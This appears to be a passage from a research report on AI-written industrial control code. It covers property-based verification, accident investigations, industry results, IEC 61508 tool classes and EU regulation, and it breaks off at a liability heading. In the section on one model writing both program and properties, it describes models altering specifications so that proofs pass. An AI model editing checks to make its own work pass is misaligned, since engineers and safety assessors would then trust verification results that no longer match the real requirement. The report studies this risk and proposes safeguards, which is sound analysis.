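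For 46 of the 58 requirements (79 percent), SpecVerify's properties were logically equivalent to those a NASA team had written by hand. Four of the others had no manual property to compare with, and excluding them raises the figure to 85 percent. SpecVerify obtained correct verdicts on 27 requirements (46.5 percent), the same number as NASA's CoCoSim tool. Most of the rest timed out, which is weak evidence about the quality of the properties.

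Unlike Claude, the NASA team added an assumption that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which the document does not state. An engineer would find this assumption obvious, but adding unstated assumptions can hide a fault, so a tool should probably list them for approval. The team also connected part of a property to a constant 0 by mistake, and their check would have ignored inputs above 50. Claude's version avoided this error.

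So manually written properties are not a perfect standard either. Wang and colleagues still recommend human review, because their automatic workflow gave nobody a chance to correct a misreading before the check.

### One model for both the program and its properties

Having one language model write both the program and the property it is checked against takes little effort and can catch real faults. A model may interpret a requirement correctly and still put two lines of the program in the wrong order. It may well get the property right, because the property is usually much shorter than the program and doesn't depend on the order of assignments. Properties are also easier to review, since an engineer can read ten sentences in FRETish faster than 200 lines of ST.

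When a model writes both a program and its specification, the same misreading can end up in both, as it can when a model writes tests for its own program. Tu and colleagues warn of this for generated code and assertions.

Using a second model may help less than it seems. On the manual-override requirement, four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested got all five attempts wrong. Models from different companies can evidently get the same sentence wrong, and they often made the same mistake.

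A model may also change the requirement to make a proof succeed. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, had language models add the annotations that a program verifier needs to 303 C functions. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92 percent of the functions' contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees. In the remaining 8 percent, a successful proof could have been about a different requirement. These were not PLC programs, but a model that can edit both the requirement and what is checked against it could do the same in any language.

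None of these studies checked the same programs against properties written by the model that wrote the programs, by another model and by an engineer, and counted the faults each set caught. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much it helps to have the properties written independently. Still, it seems possible to keep most of the benefit of using one model for both tasks while placing a few restrictions on it. The model can draft the properties from the requirement before any code exists, and someone who knows the plant can correct and approve them. After that, the model should be able to change the program but not the properties. If a check fails because a property is wrong, the same person has to approve the change to that property.

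## Evidence from industry: accident investigations and firms using AI-written control code

Accident investigations show what kinds of error can get past review, testing and commissioning, although the ones discussed here are old and involve only logic written by people. Firms that use language models to write control code have also begun to publish results, mostly about the time they save.

### The HSE's 34 incidents

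A well-known count comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet for people who design, make, install or use control systems. It analyses 34 incidents, 22 of them only in summary. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes as percentages, and the last column converts these into numbers of incidents:

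| Where the primary cause lay | Share (%) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44 | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20 | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15 | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15 | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6 | 2 |

HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness and chose incidents in which an obvious defect could have been prevented, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample of 34, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share attributed to specification would run from about 29 to 61 percent. The incidents are also more than 30 years old. HSE kept the analysis from the first edition of 1995, though it maintained in 2003 that the lessons still applied.

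Newer evidence doesn't give a comparable breakdown. An article from the engineering society SOE describes an HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents, but reports common themes instead of a count by phase. In one of its examples, an engineer entered a machine through an interlocked gate, and the machine restarted because the interlock had failed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper from a system-safety group at MIT, argues that losses in which every component works as designed are becoming more common, but gives no figures for this.

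In HSE's sample, specification errors outnumber design and implementation errors by three to one. The formal checks at CERN and GSI found relatively more faults in the programs. This difference may arise because reviews and tests compare a program with its specification, so they remove many programming faults but leave errors in the specification. The samples are too small to confirm this.

If HSE's proportions still held, a language model that never made a programming mistake would prevent at most five of every 34 incidents, plus any of the seven caused by later changes in which the error was in the code. A perfect model checker using the same specifications would have much the same limit. In practice, model checking might prevent more, because writing precise properties often exposes gaps in the requirements.

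A specification error can be very simple. *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that used its ordinary water supply for firefighting. An alarm was meant to sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could arrange another supply. Someone then shut off the water by mistake, but the alarm did not sound because pressure remained trapped in the pipe. The property "if the pressure is low, the alarm sounds" held throughout, but the staff needed to know whether water was available.

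### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died and 56 were hurt. The logic that controls an airliner's braking devices works much like an interlock, although an airliner's computers are not PLCs.

After touchdown, panels on the wings called spoilers reduce the lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully at the wrong moment in flight could cause a crash, so the computers wait for signs that the aircraft is on the ground. In simplified form:

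```
OnGround  := LeftLegCompressed AND RightLegCompressed;
Spoilers  := Armed AND (OnGround OR WheelsSpinning);
Reversers := Selected AND OnGround;
```

The control tower had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew the approach faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. They touched down very lightly with the aircraft banked to the right. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left landing gear leg was not compressed enough for the computers to detect a landing. The wheels also did not spin up quickly enough on the wet runway to meet the other condition. The spoilers and reversers came on about nine seconds late, and an aircraft at 150 knots covers nearly 700 metres in nine seconds.

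The logic worked as its designers had specified, and a model checker would have proved that the reversers never open unless both legs are compressed. But the pilots also needed the braking devices to work soon after landing, and no input directly measured whether the aircraft had landed. The logic inferred this from leg compression and wheel speed, just as HighLevel is used to infer that a tank is full. Checking that the devices work within a set time after landing could have revealed the problem, but only if the check also included a model of the aircraft touching down on one side on a wet runway.

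The spoilers' deployment also depended partly on conditions that the spoilers help create. They press the aircraft onto the runway, which helps compress the landing-gear legs and spin up the wheels. The gripper in MAT-E02 had a similar problem, but its condition was never met, whereas the aircraft eventually settled onto both legs.

Looser conditions would have let the braking devices activate sooner but made them more likely to activate in flight. A proof about the code cannot determine how loose the conditions should be, because that depends on how aircraft land and how bad each outcome would be.

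The logic was only part of the cause. In its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but it also named design features that limited braking. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) points out that nobody can judge whether a particular computer's behaviour mattered without numbers. The nine-second delay therefore has to be weighed against the aircraft's speed, the wind and the water on the runway.

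### A chemical release near Widnes

A process-plant accident at International Biosynthetics, near Widnes in north-west England, involved both programming and specification errors. On 7 December 1991, a runaway reaction broke a pipe connection and released more than three tonnes of chemicals. The cloud drifted four kilometres and affected about 60 people. HSE's *Release of Chemicals from International Biosynthetics Ltd* (1993) attributes the reaction to unexpected water in the reactor.

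A computer controlled the plant, and its program contained a serious fault. If the reactor got hotter than 100 °C, emergency cooling water was supposed to flow through the jacket around it. The program did this only if the jacket was circulating hot water at the time. Otherwise it shut off the coolant, and an operator had to turn it back on. In simplified form:

```
IF Temperature > 100 THEN
    Coolant := HotWaterMode;
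END_IF;
```

A model checker would easily find this fault if it checked that coolant flows whenever the temperature is above 100 °C. Several earlier batches had overheated without revealing it. Each time, the cooling had come on and seemed to solve the problem. HSE called the fault potentially dangerous but concluded that it did not contribute to this release.

The test for water was one of the problems that did contribute. After filling the reactor with toluene, a solvent, operators added a small amount of liquefied phosgene, a toxic gas. Phosgene gives off heat when it reacts with water, so a temperature rise of 1 °C was supposed to reveal any water. But the company had apparently never checked whether so little phosgene would cause a measurable rise. On the night before the release, brine at −10 °C had also been cooling the reactor for nine hours, so any water inside had probably frozen.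 The test could therefore pass even if water was present, much like a property that holds vacuously.

The toluene measurement was also wrong. The control screen showed new toluene flowing into the reactor, but a valve was closed and none arrived. The flow meter was defective and could show a flow when there was none. With too little toluene, the liquid would not reach the temperature sensor, so the water test could fail for a second reason.

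The hazard assessment team had considered what would happen with too little toluene and decided that the flow meter was a sufficient precaution, without considering that it might give a false reading. The same mismatch between screen and valve had happened once before. A supervisor had opened the valve and completed the transfer, but nobody reported the mismatch.

If the specification had required the program to add toluene until the meter read two tonnes, a program proved correct against it would still have left the reactor short of toluene. Formal verification could have removed the cooling fault, but the accident would probably have happened anyway.

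### ABB's evaluation on ten plants

Firms' reports on AI-written code cover an earlier stage, when engineers turn a customer's requirements into a program. For a medium-sized plant, this can take ten engineers more than a year, according to Koziolek and colleagues at ABB. Their workflow, Spec2Control, starts from a control narrative, a prose document of 5 to more than 500 pages. A language model selects function blocks from a library, connects them and sets their parameters. Ordinary software then turns the result into a function block diagram. Because the blocks have already been extensively tested, the model has fewer opportunities for error than if it wrote everything from scratch.

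In 2025, the researchers ran Spec2Control with GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten narratives and compared the results with diagrams that experts had reviewed:

| Part of the diagram | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Choice of control strategy, such as keeping two flows in proportion | 100 |
| Function blocks for that strategy | 99.6 |
| Connections for that strategy | 98.6 |
| Alarm parameters | 97.1 |

The last figure means that five of 173 alarm parameters were wrong or missing, or one for every two plants.

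The percentages exclude glue logic, the researchers' term for the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks. This part can be written in many valid ways, so comparing it with a reference diagram would have marked valid versions as errors. But much of the interlocking happens there, so the 98.6 percent figure is weak evidence about the logic that most resembles the pump's interlock.

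Koziolek and colleagues report that the model turned the interlocks in the narratives into correct Boolean expressions, but sometimes left out safety features that the test library did not support well, such as conditions that allow a flow only while a level is within a certain range. They wrote this simplified library for the public test, so a commercial library might avoid some of these omissions.

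The researchers did not run the diagrams against simulated sensors and actuators. They rely on later simulation and factory acceptance tests to catch errors. When Tu and colleagues ran Structured Text (ST) programs based on the same plant descriptions, the best combination of model and workflow scored only about 65 out of 100. The two results measure different things, but the gap suggests that control logic with correct connections may still behave incorrectly.

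The narratives were also easier than many real ones, which may be contradictory or incomplete. A language model wrote the test narratives from textbook descriptions and plant diagrams, and engineers reviewed them before the test. Koziolek and colleagues also tried Spec2Control on several commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt factory. They report equally good results for self-contained sections without step-by-step sequences, but give no figures.

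### How ABB calculated the saving

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that Spec2Control saves 94 to 96 percent of the engineering time. This is a calculation from assumed times, since nobody timed engineers working with and without the tool. The researchers first estimated how long it takes to review a diagram, allowing, for example, one minute per connection, and got a median of 42.8 minutes. They then assumed that drawing the diagram by hand takes two to three times as long, and that correcting obvious errors in an AI-written one takes five minutes:

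```
Manual construction:   2 × 42.8 = 85.6 min   to   3 × 42.8 = 128.4 min
Saving:                1 − 5/85.6 = 94.2%    to   1 − 5/128.4 = 96.1%
```

The calculation leaves out the time spent checking the logic, because both methods need it. Adding 42.8 minutes of review to each method reduces the saving to between 63 and 72 percent. If an AI-written diagram took twice as long to review, perhaps because the reviewer had not designed it, the saving would fall to between 29 and 47 percent. These figures do not include testing and commissioning.

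### KUKA's 45 percent

KUKA's figure comes from actual projects but is harder to examine. According to Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at KUKA, programming and debugging the PLC for a typical custom project takes about one person-month. The average reported reduction in development time across several internal projects was 45 percent, or about nine working days per project.

The researchers do not say how many projects there were, how they measured the time or what they compared it with. In one place they call the result a 45 percent improvement in efficiency, which, taken literally, means only 31 percent less time. Engineers may also have chosen the assistant for projects that suited it.

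One KUKA engineer describes a customer who asked for a complete set of PLC programs the day before a holiday, with commissioning to follow. Using an AI assistant, the team finished the code in one day instead of working overtime. However, the engineer gave this account before the code had gone on site, so it is evidence of the assistant's speed but not of whether the programs worked.

KUKA runs two DeepSeek models on its own systems for internal work, to keep project data inside the company. Both did worse than GPT-5.5 in the researchers' plant-based test. Firms with strict confidentiality rules may therefore use weaker models than those with the best published scores.

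### An assistant that knows the plant

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that gets more information about the plant. Before it writes code, it receives the list of inputs and outputs, the variable names, the hardware configuration and the existing programs. It can then give advice, write code, compile it and load it onto a Mitsubishi PLC. The engineer starts each compilation and must confirm every deployment.

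The researchers, from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, demonstrated the assistant on a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The assistant could not write correct code from the signal lists alone. The researchers also had to explain where the magazines were, that a sensor is TRUE when its magazine is loaded, and which way the conveyor moves, which is information that signal lists rarely contain.

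In the published example, the engineer asks for a sequence of discs, compiles the code and loads it onto the machine. The compiler is the only check before deployment. A person who approves a program on that basis can stop an obviously unsuitable change, but has little chance of spotting a wrong priority or a missing interlock. This may be acceptable for a demonstration machine that pushes small discs off a belt, but approving code for a press would need much better evidence, such as test results and a list of the properties checked.

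Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured how well the assistant works. They plan to compare it with a version that lacks the plant information.

### Defects that nobody counts

The reports from ABB, KUKA and Fraunhofer do not include the number of faults engineers found at factory acceptance, during commissioning or in service. Without these numbers, a firm can't tell whether it has saved time or only moved work to a later stage. At KUKA, for example, if two engineers spent three extra days on site fixing faults, they would use up six of the nine days saved. A fault that appears only after a year of operation would not show up in the project's development time.

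Better studies of the engineers would also help. Kersting and Benndorf note that evaluations of conversational assistants don't measure how many exchanges a task takes, what causes corrections or how much mental effort the work requires. They add that the commercial assistants lack controlled evaluation data. Engineers' opinions alone can't supply this evidence, because an engineer who likes an assistant may not know which faults it left in the code.

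A useful controlled study would give comparable jobs to engineers with and without an AI assistant and have independent testers look for faults in the results. It would follow the programs through commissioning and at least their first year of operation, and record whether each fault came from the specification, the code or a later change. HSE's categories would be a reasonable starting point for classifying the faults. The study would need many projects, because serious faults are rare and plants differ widely.

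### Accidents and AI-written code

None of these accounts describes an accident caused by AI-written control code. This is unsurprising because the accident reports predate language models, and most of the firms' reports end before the code has been in service for long.

The absence of such accidents from the public record would not prove much either. Many of the tools are new, and a control program may run for 20 years before an unusual combination of inputs exposes a fault. Investigators may also not learn whether a person or an AI wrote a particular line, especially if engineers have edited it. They might attribute the accident mainly to the operators, as the Warsaw commission did with the crew. Near misses, like the supervisor's discovery of the closed toluene valve, can be missing from the public record entirely.

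Statistics set a further limit. Suppose AI-written logic has run for *n* plant-years without an accident, and let *p* be the chance of an accident in one plant-year. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with this record, at 95 percent confidence, follows from:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

After 1,000 plant-years without an accident traced to AI-written code, the true rate of accidents caused by the code could still be as high as three per 1,000 plant-years. If investigators traced only one in ten of these accidents to the code, that upper limit would rise to 30 per 1,000. Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers because the firms do not report how many plants run AI-written logic. The lack of reported accidents is therefore poor evidence that the code is safe, and equally poor evidence that it is dangerous and that firms are hiding it.

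Better records would make it possible to tell whether AI-written code contributes to accidents. HSE's *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems* presents a scheme for learning from incidents that involve electrical, electronic or programmable systems. Investigators using such a scheme could also record which tool wrote the relevant code, what checks the code passed and who approved it. Otherwise, an accident caused by a language model's mistake may be recorded only as a design error.

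## Safety standards and product rules: what must be shown before use

Engineers have to decide whether to trust a safety function before accident statistics exist for it. Functional safety standards set out the evidence they need. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants and IEC 62061 to machines. ISO 13849 also applies to machines, and covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts as well as electrical ones. Product law, regulators and contracts often rely on these standards, although the standards are not laws themselves.

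Safety standards apply to safety functions and hardly cover ordinary control logic, such as the pump's high-level interlock. The tank's second level sensor, which cuts power to the pump motor, is part of a safety function, so its program must meet the standard.

### Safety integrity levels

A hazard assessment determines how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. IEC 61508 expresses the result as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level has one failure band for functions that have to act at most once a year, and another for functions that act more often or continuously:

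| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The machine standards go no higher than SIL 3. ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e, where level d corresponds to SIL 2 and level e to SIL 3.

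Suppose the parts of the tank's safety function fail dangerously, without anyone noticing, at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Technicians test the function once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, and the chance that the function fails when needed is:

```
λ × T / 2 = 0.000002 × 8760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088
```

This is just under 1 in 100, so the hardware reaches SIL 2.

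The calculation covers broken sensors and stuck relays but leaves out the program. A programming error causes what the standards call a systematic failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, defines this as a failure with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation can eliminate. If the safety program contained the pump's manual-mode fault, it would fail every time the tank overfilled in manual mode. If that accounted for 5 percent of overfills, the chance of failure would be:

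```
0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.058
```

The function would then only reach SIL 1. But nobody knows the percentage for an undiscovered fault, so IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at higher SILs instead of giving software a failure rate. ISO (2026), a technical report on estimating performance levels, also leaves out the software requirements.

For the same reason, nobody can convert a benchmark score into a SIL. GPT-5.5's pass rate on CycleBench, for instance, is not the probability that a particular program will work when needed.

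Faults in ordinary logic can also reduce safety without breaking any of these rules. IEC 61511 lets designers assume at most a tenfold risk reduction from an ordinary control system. Suppose the pump's ordinary interlock prevents nine out of ten overfills, so the safety function has to act only once every ten years. A spill would then happen about once in 1,100 years. If an AI-written change disabled the interlock, the safety function would have to act every year, and a spill would happen about once in 110 years, even though the safety function would still meet SIL 2.

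### What the standards require of software

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, applies to software in a safety system and to software used to develop one, according to its publisher's abstract (IEC, 2010). A language model that writes a safety program therefore falls within its scope.

The tables in IEC 61508-3 grade development methods for each SIL, for example as "recommended" or "highly recommended". The 2010 edition makes no recommendation on formal methods for specifying requirements or formal proof for verifying software at SIL 1, recommends both at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends both at SIL 4. Developers have to justify skipping a highly recommended method. SIL 3 is the highest level used for machines, and process plants rarely exceed it, so most developers never have to explain why they didn't use a model checker. This is probably another reason formal checking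 stayed rare.

A newer specification, IEC TS 61508-3-2 (IEC, 2024), describes what a developer can prove, using "assurance points". Each point consists of two items and a mathematically provable property that links them. One point could link the safety requirements to the source code, and another could link the source code to the compiled program. The requirements must first be written in formal notation, the step that engineers at CERN and elsewhere found hardest.

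IEC 61508 also requires a functional safety assessment by somebody independent of the developers. The minimum depends on the SIL:

| Level | Who may assess the safety system |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or, in harder cases, an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or, in harder cases, an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

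The harder cases include complex designs, new technology and types of design the developers have not built before. A firm's first AI-written safety program could well be one of these cases. For process plants, IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. The current edition of IEC 62061 (IEC, 2026) also sets independence requirements for verifying and validating software.

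The assessment rules refer to people and organisations, so having a second AI agent review the first one's code does not satisfy them. An engineer who prompts a language model and accepts its program acts as a developer, so someone else must assess the program.

### Restricted languages and certified blocks

The standards favour languages that limit what a programmer can write. IEC 61511 calls them limited variability languages and includes ladder diagrams and function block diagrams. They have no pointers and allow few complicated loops, so programs are more predictable and easier to review. Developers who use a general-purpose language often restrict it to a subset for similar reasons. According to IEC's 2024 specification, such a subset should give every program an unambiguous meaning. Some restrictions are quite old-fashioned. Several statements in IEC 61508-3 seem to exclude object-oriented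 languages altogether, according to IEC (2025), a report on object-oriented software.

Certified function blocks reduce the work further. A manufacturer gets a block, such as one for an emergency stop or a two-hand control, assessed once. Each project that uses the block then only has to show that its engineers chose, connected and configured it correctly.

Language models have mostly written Structured Text, which IEC 61511 does not count as a limited variability language, so a safety program written in it has to meet the fuller requirements of IEC 61508-3. Newer tools, such as Siemens' agent, also write ladder logic. A model that connects certified blocks has fewer ways to make mistakes, but it can still connect the wrong signal or set a ten-second delay where the process needs one second.

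### The tool classes

Software used during development, such as an editor or a compiler, is an offline support tool. IEC 61508 sorts these tools into three classes by the harm an error in the tool could do:

| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Usual examples | Use of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | It cannot affect the running program | Text editor, document archive | Summarising meeting notes |
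| T2 | It can hide a fault but cannot create one | Model checker, test software | Writing properties or tests |
| T3 | It can create a fault, directly or indirectly | Compiler, code generator | Writing or repairing the program |

The last column is an interpretation, since the 2010 edition predates language models. The best argument against classifying a code-writing model as T3 is that a text editor also produces source code but belongs to T1. On this view, an assistant that suggests code is a more helpful editor, because an engineer reads and accepts every line.

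But a language model, unlike an editor, determines what the program does. If it places the manual-mode lines below the interlock, it has created the fault itself, and an engineer can easily accept the fault by mistake. The T3 definition also includes indirect contributions to the running code, with no exception for output that somebody reads first. T3 therefore seems the right class for a model that writes safety code. A model that also writes the program's tests has a T2 role as well.

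Rockwell's assistant avoids the problem because it cannot modify safety code. Its explanations can still affect that code indirectly if an engineer relies on a wrong one when making changes.

### Whether a language model could be qualified

A project that uses T2 or T3 tools needs documents that define what each tool does and how engineers may use it. Developers must also assess how much they rely on each tool and how it could fail. For a T3 tool, they need evidence that it behaves as documented, from validation tests, a record of successful use, or both. Training slides from a certification company (UL, 2024) list other routes that safety standards offer, such as built-in error detection or developing the tool to a safety standard.

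A general language model would struggle to meet these requirements because no document defines the correct program for every requirement an engineer might write in ordinary English. Developers of a compiler, by contrast, can test it against the definition of the programming language.

By the same 3/*n* limit that applies to accident-free plant-years, showing through testing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one program in 1,000 is wrong would also take about 3,000 programs without an error, all for tasks that resemble the real project. On CycleBench, GPT-5.5 got roughly one program in seven wrong. Newer models presumably do better, but they would have to be far better to pass such a test.

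A record of successful use is hard to build because makers replace their models every few months, and each new version of a tool needs its own justification. A hosted model may also change without the user noticing. Running a fixed model on local hardware, as KUKA does for internal work, would prevent these changes, but correct output would still be undefined.

A narrower tool is more likely to be qualifiable. With ABB's Spec2Control, for example, developers could qualify the ordinary software that produces the diagram like any other code generator, and engineers could review the language model's choice of blocks as configuration. The language model would still be unqualified, but the project would depend on it for much less.

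### Checking the output instead

IEC 61508 also allows a project to use a T3 tool without evidence that it behaves as documented, provided the project has effective measures to control failures caused by faults in the tool. *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA* (Krauss, Rejzek and Hilbes, 2015) compares tool qualification under IEC 61508 with the rules for railways, aviation and cars. The aviation standard, DO-178C, is the clearest about when a tool needs qualification. It requires qualification only if the tool replaces or automates part of the required process and nobody verifies its output.

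So, in principle, checking the output can replace qualifying the language model. The project would assume nothing about the model's reliability and check its program as it would check one written by a person. This is probably the most practical reading of the standard, but it makes the project depend heavily on those checks.

A model checker then becomes an important T2 tool that needs its own documentation and assessment. The assessment is meant to consider failures like that of an early build of ESBMC-PLC, which wrongly passed the stairwell program as safe. One defence would be to use two model checkers with different translations, as Dantas and colleagues did.

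The properties also need to cover enough of the program. The ones supplied with Dantas and colleagues' test programs did not. Proving a few properties is a poor substitute for qualification unless reviews and tests cover the rest. A pass mark of 80 percent, like the one in the Agents4PLC benchmark, would be unacceptable for a safety function.

Finally, the standard requires records of how the developers got from the safety requirements to the code. A language model can produce a plausible design document in seconds, even for a program it has already written. Such a document describes the code but is not evidence that anyone designed the code to meet the requirements. Assessors may have to check the order in which the documents were written and ask the engineers to explain the design.

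### The new edition and the documents on AI

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. The catalogue entry for Part 3 still listed it as in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 2010 edition remains in force until the new one is published.

The new Part 3 clarifies the requirements for formal methods, adds requirements for regression testing, and aligns its guidance on limited variability programming with the 2025 edition of IEC 61131-3. Regression testing matters especially for AI agents because an agent can rewrite a whole block to fix one line. Part 3 also adds requirements for support tools in Annex H. In the 2025 draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), this annex is mandatory and classifies tools "in the usage context". That wording would suit language models, since the same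 model can be used both to summarise a document and to write an interlock.

The new edition has much less on AI itself. Its general part, described in IEC (2026), clarifies how AI fits into the scope but mainly refers readers to other guidance. The 2010 edition lists AI only as a way of correcting faults in a running system and does not recommend it for that use at SIL 2 or above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main guidance, and it explicitly covers using AI to design and develop safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It classifies AI by use and by technology. In uses A1 and A2, AI is part of the safety system itself, while in B1 and B2 it is used only during development, for example as an offline support tool. B1 applies where the function developed with AI can make automated decisions, such as a safety program that shuts off a pump by itself.

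Existing safety standards are enough for technology in Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, deep-learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. If a model's class also applied to everything it writes, a Class III model could not contribute to a safety function at all. However, the report allows different elements to have different classes, and it does not settle whether a program takes the class of the model that wrote it. A ladder program could reasonably count as an ordinary element even if the model is in Class III, because an engineer can review and test the finished program with existing methods whoever wrote it.

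ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that will set requirements, is in preparation. ISO/IEC (2024) registered Part 1, which covers the requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* lists its proposed scope, which includes AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

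### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets legal safety requirements before selling it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions.

Under the regulation, hardware faults, software faults and logic errors in a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. The maker assesses the risks, reduces them, compiles technical documents and declares that the machine conforms. A machine that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can ask for the source code or program logic of safety software if they need it to check conformity. The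 control system must also record each version of the safety software loaded after the machine went on sale, and keep that record for five years after the upload.

For most machines, the maker can do the whole assessment itself. But an independent body must always assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines that contain such systems.

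A ladder program does not evolve, even if a language model wrote it. It runs the same logic in every scan until somebody changes it. The stricter procedure therefore does not apply, and a maker can generally certify AI-written logic the same way it certifies logic written by its own engineers. The stricter procedure could apply if an AI agent stayed connected to the machine and kept revising its safety logic, because their combined behaviour would then evolve.

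Anyone who later makes a substantial modification takes on the maker's obligations for the affected part. A software change can qualify if the maker did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard, or increases a risk, that calls for significant new protective measures. A plant engineer who asks an assistant to "speed up the press" could therefore make a substantial modification without touching any hardware.

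### The AI Act and fixed code

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Machinery was originally subject to these rules directly. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this and postponed the main dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force and moves machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime |
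| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including AI safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery |

The European Commission has to write the equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

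All this matters for AI-written control code only if the code itself counts as an AI system. Under the AI Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The pump program applies three fixed lines of logic to its inputs and infers nothing, so it appears to be ordinary software.

The Act's preamble makes this less certain. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and a language model is not a natural person. It also says that inference can happen while developers are building a system. Someone could therefore argue that an AI-written interlock is an AI system. The argument seems weak, because a program outside that exclusion must still meet the definition, and the finished program cannot infer. It would also have the odd result that two identical programs had different legal status depending on whether a person or a model wrote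 them.

The assistant an engineer uses to write the code is an AI system, but it isn't a component of the machine. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI agent that adjusts a running plant could meet the second condition even if its only purpose is to save energy. Under the amendment's preamble, systems meant solely for automation or optimisation do not perform a safety function, but they can still meet the second condition.

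So neither law sets special requirements for fixed control code written by an AI, and neither appears to require the maker to tell the machine's buyer that an AI wrote it. The AI Act does require providers of text-generating systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. If program code counts as text, the marking might help investigators work out who wrote a faulty line, but a compiler would probably remove it.

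### Official guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives owners and operators of critical infrastructure voluntary advice on AI in industrial control. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States (led by CISA), Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it jointly on 3 December 2025.

The principles state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because AI can be unreliable and invent information. People remain responsible for functional safety. The agencies also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing.

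The advice mainly concerns AI that works alongside a running plant. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models to be used closer to the equipment. Where AI actively updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state that give a person the chance to intervene. They also recommend testing away from the live plant first and then with real hardware, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

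It is less clear whether an engineer who has a language model draft an interlock is letting the model make a safety decision. The agencies seem to have had operators and live systems in mind. But if the requirement doesn't say whether manual mode may override a full-tank condition, the order of two lines in the model's code determines the answer, and the controller applies it in every scan for years. An owner who wants to follow the principles here could have one person set all such priorities before the model writes any code, and have a second person check that the program follows them.

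CISA and its partners also recommend that owners use contracts to learn where suppliers use AI in their products, and that AI vendors disclose any sign that a system can give improper advice. An owner could ask an integrator for similar information about control code, such as which model wrote it and which checks it passed. Neither EU law appears to require this disclosure, so the contract may be the only way to get it.

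## Who is liable when verified logic causes harm

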